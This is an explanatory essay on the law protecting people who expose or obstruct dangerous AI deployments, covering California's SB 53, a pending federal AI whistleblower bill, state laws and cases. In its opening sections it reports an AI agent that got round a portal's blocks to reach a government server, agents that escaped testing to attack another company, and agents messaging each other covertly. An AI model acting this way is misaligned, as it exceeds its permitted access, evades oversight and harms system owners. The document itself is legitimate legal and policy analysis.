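# How the law treats, and should treat, people who expose or obstruct dangerous AI deployments

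## What exposing and obstructing AI deployments involves, and how the law can respond

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. In the AI industry, these insiders are mostly engineers, researchers and safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Other people try to stop the work itself, including employees who refuse to do it and activists who sue, block a door or damage equipment. Several bodies of law apply. Employment law determines whether a company may dismiss an employee who speaks up, contract and trade secret law determine what she may reveal, and criminal law covers trespass, damage and violence.

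### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, in this case by using websites. In an internal test, OpenAI had the agent research public spending on medicine without the safeguards usual in public models. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote and read back a small test file. These details come from OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whose timeline is based largely on correspondence tabled in parliament.

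One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government server early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after going back over billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. People at OpenAI therefore knew about the breach about four weeks before the Australian government did and about six weeks before the public did.

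OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

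The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Deputy Prime Minister called the impact relatively minor. No one blew the whistle. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, late and at a time of its own choosing. The Australian government is only now considering a rule that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. An OpenAI engineer who thought in mid-August that the government should know immediately would have had to weigh telling it herself against the risk to her job and any confidentiality agreement she had signed.

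Some earlier cases are less clear. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems, but it did not tell the public or the FBI (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had been posting messages to one another on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred from this traffic that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down (Fortune, 2026). The traffic doesn't show who knew what. OpenAI replied that it had regarded the episode as similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

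### The range of conduct

Most people who worry about a danger at work start by telling someone at work. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. The story is in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, and the way it became public matters as much as the emails. Employees without permission to speak gave the reporters their account, and the reporters saw internal messages. A concern that began as an internal report had become a statement to the press and, on the face of it, a leak of documents. (OpenAI's spokesman said that the company has internal channels for safety concerns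 and takes them seriously.)

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is similar. After the 2023 hack, Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) reports his claim that the company cited a leak of other information but that its real motive was political.

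An insider can also report to a public authority or warn the public directly. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several former AI employees then spoke about their own departures, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

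All of these people inform. Obstruction is conduct meant to stop or delay an activity itself. Its mildest form is refusal, as when an engineer declines to work on a launch she thinks is unsafe. In a blockade, which goes further, protesters sit in front of a company's doors so that staff cannot get in. The conviction of the activist Wynd Kaufmyn arose from protests against OpenAI. Sabotage would include corrupting a training run or deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The most extreme form is violence against people. People can also try to stop an activity by legal means. In November 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court to halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade-press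 report.

Three questions sort the range. Is the person an insider or an outsider? Does she inform or stop? Is what she does lawful?

| Conduct | Who does it | Informs or stops | Usual legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Insider | Informs | Lawful, but the employer may often dismiss |
| Report to a regulator | Either | Informs | Lawful; some statutes protect the insider |
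| Statement to the press | Either | Informs | Lawful for most outsiders; an insider may breach a contract |
| Leak of documents | Mostly insider | Informs | Often a breach of contract, sometimes a crime |
| Refusal to work | Insider | Stops | Lawful, but the employer may usually dismiss |
| Lawsuit to halt the work | Mostly outsider | Stops | Lawful |
| Blockade | Mostly outsider | Stops | Usually a minor crime |
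| Sabotage | Either | Stops | Crime, often a serious one |
| Violence | Either | Stops | Crime, usually a serious one |

An insider has access to facts that nobody else has, but has also accepted obligations to an employer in return for a salary. An outsider has no such obligations, but has no right to be in the building. The difference between informing people about a deployment and stopping it matters more morally than the difference between insiders and outsiders. Someone who informs leaves the decision to a manager, an official or the voters, who may look at the evidence and let the deployment continue, whereas someone who chains the doors shut makes the decision for them, at least temporarily. Much of the theory of civil disobedience concerns cases between the two, since a sit-in can be mainly a way of getting heard.

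The argument for protecting insiders is that they can reveal information developers don't publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommends whistleblower protection as one way to reduce it. This reasoning supports protecting people who write memos, complain to the attorney general or perhaps leak information, but protecting people who commit sabotage would need a separate argument.

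### The range of legal responses

Faced with any of this conduct, a legal system can be generous, indifferent or severe, and there are several grades of each.

At its most generous, the law can reward people who expose a problem. Police forces pay for tips that help to solve a burglary. Companies offer rewards too. OpenAI paid the security firm Hacktron $6,500 for revealing a way into its systems, after first objecting to how the researchers had gone about it. Breaking into a computer system to prove a point may be rewarded if the owner has given permission, but without permission it can be a crime.

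Protecting people who make disclosures means forbidding others to retaliate against them. Retaliation is any harm inflicted because of a disclosure, including dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit. For example, a warehouse may not dismiss a worker for telling a safety inspector about a locked fire exit. California's 2025 statute SB 53 gives similar protection to some employees of frontier AI developers.

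Toleration means only that the state does not punish the conduct. A waiter who tells his friends that the restaurant's fish is old breaks no law, so the state leaves him alone, but it doesn't stop his boss from firing him either. Officials can also tolerate conduct that breaks a rule, as when a police officer sees a pedestrian cross against the light and does nothing.

A court excuses someone when it accepts that she broke a rule but declines to hold her liable. A typical example is a driver who runs a red light because a robber in the back seat is holding a gun. Criminal lawyers use the word more narrowly, for an act that was wrong but for which the person is not to blame. They call an act justified if it was the right thing to do, such as smashing a car window to get a baby out of the heat. The necessity defence is a justification. The defendant goes free either way, but only a justification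 means that the court approved of what she did, which matters a good deal to a protester who wants vindication.

Penalties and punishments both impose a burden for breaking a rule, but a punishment also expresses moral condemnation. A parking fine is a penalty, while a prison sentence for burglary is a punishment. A penalty can be more severe than a punishment. For example, a company can pay more for filing its accounts late than a shoplifter pays for a theft, even though only the shoplifter is morally condemned.

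Legislators create rewards and protections, prosecutors decide whom to charge, and judges and juries decide whether conduct was justified or excused, whether to convict, and what sentence to impose. A city's prosecutor may therefore decline to charge a protester one year and prosecute similar conduct the next, without any change in the written law.

### Some legal terms

In every American state except Montana, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason, or none, unless the law specifically forbids that reason. (Britain and Australia give many employees a general right not to be unfairly dismissed.) An American whistleblower therefore needs a statute or recognised exception that covers her disclosure, and she must prove why she lost her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)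 gives the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. The paper argues that almost nobody could prove retaliation on such facts, and that colleagues learn from such cases that objecting is risky.

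A duty of confidence requires a person to keep secret what they have learned in confidence. It may come from a contract or from the relationship itself. English courts consider whether the information was confidential, whether the circumstances made the obligation clear to the recipient, and whether the information was used without authorisation. American companies rely more on written agreements and on trade secret law. A non-disparagement clause is a different and broader promise by the employee not to criticise the company, even on the basis of well-known facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign one.

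Civil liability means that someone can sue, usually for money or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute, and a conviction can bring prison. A civil claimant normally has to show that her version is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Governments can bring civil cases too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging in the words of his office that the company had "misled and endangered the public", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. In Australia, a government taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. An employee who copies a model's weights onto her own drive risks both a lawsuit from the company and a criminal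 prosecution.

American criminal law divides offences into misdemeanours and felonies. As a rule, a misdemeanour carries at most a year in jail and a felony can carry more. A felony conviction also has lasting effects, which depending on the state may include losing the right to vote for a time or losing a professional licence. Simple trespass is normally a misdemeanour, while arson is a felony. A protester's future can therefore depend more on whether she damaged anything on the way in than on how long she stayed.

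Finally, a bill is a proposal before a legislature, and it binds nobody until it becomes a statute. American bills already have "Act" in their titles, so they are easily mistaken for statutes. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even a statute may not apply as soon as it is enacted. New York has enacted its RAISE Act, which will require large developers to report safety incidents promptly, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

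### The question

The right legal response is easy to choose for the mildest and most extreme conduct, since hardly anyone would punish a memo to the board or reward arson. It is harder to choose for cases in between, such as an engineer who calls a foreign government before her employer has finished its review, a researcher who gives test results to a reporter, or a protester who keeps staff out of an office for an hour.

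AI makes these cases harder because some of the people involved fear catastrophic harm from conduct that may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Some of those risks are catastrophic, meaning mass death, mass injury or very large damage, though Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. If the danger is real, an early warning matters far more than an employer's secrets, and an hour's trespass is trivial by comparison. But a person who believes that everyone's life is at stake can find a justification for almost anything, and a judge has no good way to test the belief. An agent loose in a power grid could do far more harm than one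 that reads aggregate health statistics, and it is an open question how much that difference should count for the employee who reveals the agent or the stranger who tries to switch it off.

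## Protection for reporting dangers that may break no law

Suppose a model gives testers good instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company decides to release it anyway. No federal statute sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, so the decision may be legal. An employee who tells the government has reported a danger but perhaps not an offence, and many states protect employees only if they report an offence.

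### The illegality test and the danger test

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, forbids retaliation against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. A bookkeeper who reasonably suspects tax fraud and reports it is protected even if there was an innocent explanation. But the section does not protect her if she reports an investment scheme that she thinks will ruin the customers but knows to be legal.

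A danger test protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a threat to the public, even if no one has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it doesn't cover private employees. Federal protection for private employees is usually limited to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside these categories.

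They also argue that the danger test is well established and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. That is true, but the word "specific" excludes many warnings. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a police chief had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and what kind it was. It would not have protected a warning about harm that could arise only in speculative or improbable conditions. The chief won, partly because she could point to particular roads with too few officers. An AI researcher who reports that a particular model helped testers with a particular pathogen can offer similar detail. A researcher who reports that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 would need a judge willing to let the size of the harm make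 up for doubt about its likelihood.

The illegality test is defensible because it leaves the legislature to decide which risks a company may take and lets employers find out in advance what the law forbids. A danger test lets each employee reopen the question and leaves a judge with no technical training to settle it. But this argument depends on the legislature having considered the risk and decided to allow it. Lawmakers mostly have not yet made that decision for AI, so the legality of a deployment is poor evidence that anyone responsible to the public thought it acceptable.

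### What SB 53 protects

California's legislature used both tests in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the statute covers what AI companies must publish and report, but it also added a short chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code.

The chapter binds frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Within these companies it protects "covered employees", defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of the following:

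- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death, injury or property damage results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

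A researcher who tests whether models will help with weapons is clearly a covered employee, and a recruiter clearly isn't. The statute doesn't define "responsible", so it's unclear whether it covers engineers who build the monitoring tools, or who fix a safety problem once and then go back to other work.

To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the part of SB 53 that regulates developers. The first ground does not require her to believe that the developer broke any law.

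The danger test is narrow because of how the statute defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

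Some serious harms therefore don't qualify, no matter how many people suffer. Legal 500 mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions and so contribute to mental health crises. Such chatbots might affect thousands of people, but one at a time, and none of the three kinds of conduct fits. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would not meet the threshold on its own either, so an employee would have to argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

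Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above California's threshold, which they criticise as too high. But the second ground has no such threshold, and it covers breaches of several duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of any imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who learns that her company has hidden an incident can therefore report it under this ground without estimating how many people might die.

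### Reporting and going to court under SB 53

The chapter protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A covered employee can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports from companies and the public. A safety researcher who reports there would have to rely on section 1102.5, and so would need to suspect a violation of law. The statute exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so her name need not become public.

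Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only good faith to use it. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Sharing the reports makes it harder for executives to claim later that they never knew, but it doesn't oblige them to fix anything. Anonymity may also offer little protection in a small safety team, where a technical report may identify its author even if it is unsigned.

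Under SB 53, an employee can sue if the company retaliates. She first has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, even if it was not the main one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard lies between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard. It would help someone in the position of the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Once she connected her report to the dismissal, the company would lose if the evidence about its motives remained unclear.

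The remedies are weaker. A court may award a successful employee her legal fees. It may also issue a temporary order against the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and in deciding it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an engineer who would otherwise lose her unvested shares while waiting years for a judgment, this could matter more than a later award of money. But the chapter does not provide for a multiple of lost pay, and the statute's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failures to publish, report or follow the framework, not to retaliation.

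### Whether SB 53 covers too few people

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that it protects only a small part of the workforce. People outside safety roles also learn about unsafe models. A product manager hears why a launch date moved, and an infrastructure engineer may notice that someone has turned off a monitoring system. Contractors often do the testing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed covering more people in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill's definition of an employee included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of the most powerful models.

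Section 1107.1 preserves section 1102.5 for employees who are not covered employees, and expressly mentions their right to report violations of SB 53. Because the statute created new duties for developers, it also created new violations for these employees to report. Before 2026, a product engineer who thought his company was ignoring its own safety policy could usually report only a broken promise. He can now report a breach of the law if the company is a large frontier developer and the policy is part of its published framework.

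This answer works when the company has broken a rule, but not for dangers that break none, which were the reason for having a danger test. The requirement of reasonable cause already deals with baseless reports, which weakens the case for limiting coverage to safety staff on the ground that they are better at judging danger and less likely to raise false alarms. An engineer who has read and understood the same test results as the safety team has just as good a reason to speak.

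### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect far more people. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the Senate version, S. 1792 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

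The bill applies to any employer engaged in commerce, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues say a near-identical amendment to the annual defence bill added contractors, but S. 1792 already includes them. A company can still harm people after they leave, for example by blacklisting them, and the bill prohibits discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment.

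A covered individual could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire, by theft or other means, emerging AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough in either case. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, which is slightly too generous because a sincere but unreasonable belief wouldn't qualify.

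The bill defines an AI violation as a failure to respond to a danger, so it may not protect someone who reports the danger itself. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as one later did when it reached Hugging Face, and who warned a government body. If she had gone to her managers first and they had ignored her, the bill would clearly cover her. If she had gone straight to the government body on the morning she discovered the problem, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to do anything. A sympathetic court might answer that she reasonably believed the existing precautions were an inadequate response. It would be better to add a few words to the bill protecting disclosure of the danger itself.

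The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and members or committees of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to someone at the company who the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It doesn't mention state law violations, so a breach of SB 53 would not count as an AI violation unless it also involved a federal offence or a substantial and specific danger.

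Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The complaint would follow the procedure that protects airline employees, which has essentially the same two steps of proof as SB 53 and a 90-day filing deadline. The bill allows several years to sue, which may mislead people, because on a natural reading someone who misses the 90-day deadline can't go on to sue.

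The bill's financial remedies are stronger than California's. They include reinstatement with the seniority the employee would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months could ordinarily claim $450,000 in back pay, and the bill would make that $900,000. It is less clear whether back pay includes shares, which could matter more than salary to someone in Kokotajlo's position.

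No contract could waive these rights, and no agreement could force the employee into arbitration before she sought relief. In arbitration, a paid arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and the evidence and result usually stay private. Many employers require it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a main reason for the bill, S. 1792. But the bill does not directly forbid companies from using such agreements to discourage reports. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add that prohibition, along with temporary court orders like those available in California.

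### What happened in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions in May 2025. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so legislators often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

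By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw essentially no chance of any AI legislation before the November elections, though a few senators were still trying. Grassley asked for unanimous consent later that month, but the attempt failed. Under this procedure, the Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting.

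If the bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Grassley or another member could reintroduce the same text the next day, but it would get a new number, start again in committee and need its supporters to sign on again. Before then, the defence bill is the likelier route to passage, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill's future as uncertain because of disputes over defence spending and Iran.

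The elections may have improved the longer-term prospects of Grassley's bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but half of the bill's original sponsors belong to the incoming majority. For now, no federal statute is written specifically to protect AI workers who make a report.

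### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's chapter on employees, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, already covers reports of danger. It protects private-sector employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. A product engineer in Manhattan is therefore better protected for reporting a legal but dangerous model than one in San Francisco, despite California's SB 53. The RAISE Act's new duties will give New York employees more violations to report from January 2027.

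Illinois now belongs with New York, which Sayidali and colleagues name as the exception among states. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois employees who want to report a danger therefore do not have to depend on SB 315, the bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models that state lawmakers passed in 2026.

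The federal FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, could change the legal position in all three states. It developed out of the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that grouped whistleblower protections with rules on transparency and independent verification. The draft was later split into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act took over the transparency and verification rules. The whistleblower provisions would fit naturally in the same bill, but its effect on state law matters at least as much to employees.

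Sources disagree on whether the proposals would displace the three states' frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could do so, whereas the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave California's and Illinois's laws in place. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the three laws would be "federalized". The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

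It is debatable whether a ban on retaliation is such an obligation. A company could say that SB 53's employee chapter exists only because of catastrophic AI risk and regulates only frontier developers. California could answer that the chapter regulates how employers treat their staff, and that in any case it is not new. General laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 look safer, since they apply to employers in other industries too. If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53's duties for developers, employees could no longer report breaches of those duties. But they could report breaches of the federal duties that replaced them, because section 1102.5 also covers federal law.

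Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it displaces only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Under that version, a state rule that protects more employees than the federal rule would presumably remain in force.

### Three cases under both texts

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, and that her managers intend to release it on Monday without further safeguards. She tells the attorney general of California. Under SB 53 she is a covered employee, the attorney general is a permitted recipient, and the failed evaluation gives her reasonable cause to fear mass casualties. The company's best argument would be that the risk wasn't material because its filters would catch such requests in public use, but she needs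 only a reasonable belief that the risk was material. Her case would be much weaker if the model had failed a test of ordinary medical advice, since bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. S. 1792, if enacted, would protect her if she reported to a federal agency instead. The bill requires a failure to respond, and her managers' decision to release the model after seeing the result meets that requirement.

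Now suppose a product engineer at the same company sees the result on a shared dashboard and makes the same report. He has no responsibility for critical safety incidents, so SB 53's danger test does not protect him. Section 1102.5 protects him if he has reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and the obvious place to look for one is the company's published framework. If the company promised there not to release a model with this capability until it had added safeguards, the release would break SB 53. If the framework leaves the decision to management's judgement, he may have nothing illegal to report. His protection therefore depends on how his employer drafted its policy, and a cautious company lawyer has good reason to draft it vaguely. S. 1792 would treat him like the researcher, though a court would probably ask what someone with his training could reasonably conclude from a dashboard.

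The last case is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote a memo about the company's weak security, covering both model weights and important research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership and then, after a serious security incident, with members of the board. OpenAI formally warned him for going to the board. Some months later it dismissed him, citing a leak. The leaked material was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers. He said he had removed sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal. He also said the company had told him that the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than just warned.

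OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. The company also disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 hack and told the board before he joined.

Neither text applied in 2024, and section 1102.5 would have been little use because weak defences against espionage broke no obvious law. If SB 53 had been in force, he would first have had to show that he was a covered employee. His work on controlling models was close to the risk of losing control of one, but securing the weights was not his job. He would then have had to connect poor security with catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. A foreign government's theft of weights doesn't qualify by itself, so he would have had to argue, for example, that the stolen model might help someone make a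 weapon. It would have been simpler to claim that OpenAI was violating its published framework, which under SB 53 must describe how the company protects unreleased weights.

S. 1792 fits his case much better. It covers security lapses that might let a foreign entity acquire state-of-the-art AI, which is almost exactly what his memo described, at least where it concerned the weights. (Research secrets might not count, because the bill protects AI systems and may not extend to the ideas behind them.) Board members could plainly act on the problem, so the memo would probably have been a protected disclosure, while the document he sent to the outside researchers would not, because neither text includes them among its recipients.

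A court would then have had to decide why OpenAI dismissed him. If he could prove his account of what someone at the company told him, he would easily have shown that the memo was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for the shared document alone. The most useful evidence would have been how it treated other employees who sent similar documents outside the company but had not complained to the board.

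## Whom a whistleblower may tell

SB 53 and S. 1792 protect disclosures only to the recipients they list, and neither list includes journalists or outside researchers like the ones Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his document to. Many other laws let a whistleblower tell almost anyone but demand more of her the further the information travels from her employer, an approach called tiered disclosure. An employee usually needs only a reasonable suspicion to tell her manager. She may need better evidence to tell a regulator, and telling a newspaper generally requires a special reason, such as an emergency or an earlier report that nobody acted on.

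### The arguments for and against tiers

One argument for tiers is that they catch mistakes. An employee who sees an alarming test result may not know that a colleague repeated the test with the safeguards on and got a different answer. Her manager can quickly tell her so, but a newspaper's readers have no way of finding out. Another argument is that a false alarm or a trade secret does less damage if only a few people hear it. Finally, the employer can usually fix the problem fastest, which is the reason the Council of the European Union gave in 2019 for encouraging people to report internally first.

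The European Court of Human Rights has also treated public disclosure as a last resort. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a press officer in the prosecutor's office gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. He won, but the court said an official should go public only when telling a superior or another competent body is clearly impracticable.

The main objection to internal reporting is that the employer is often the one suspected of wrongdoing. OpenAI's executives continued their tests after two employees warned them about poor monitoring. Internal reporting also reveals to the employer who objected. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised child-safety concerns within the company. OpenAI therefore knew she had complained, whatever the true reason for her dismissal.

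Regulators can be slow, too. Even OpenAI's admission of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office. Few authorities employ anyone who could judge whether a model's answers about a pathogen are dangerous.

It makes little sense to require an employee to report to her employer first when the employer is the suspect. Suspicion of the employer does not by itself justify going to the press, because an official bound to secrecy can check the employer's account without revealing what the model can do. The case for going public is stronger when the regulator is slow or ignorant, especially if the harm could come soon. The most defensible law would therefore let employees choose freely between employer and regulator, and set stricter conditions for going public, except in emergencies. EU law is close to this.

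### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to pass laws that meet its minimum standards. An employee in Paris therefore relies on the French statute that implements it, which may be more generous than the directive but not less.

The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and job applicants who learned something during recruitment. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if the employer might retaliate against them.

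A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields that the directive lists, such as product safety, public health or data protection. This illegality test is loose, because it also covers acts that defeat the object or purpose of the rules without being plainly unlawful, and breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. The whistleblower needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. She is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake. Governments must penalise people who knowingly report something false.

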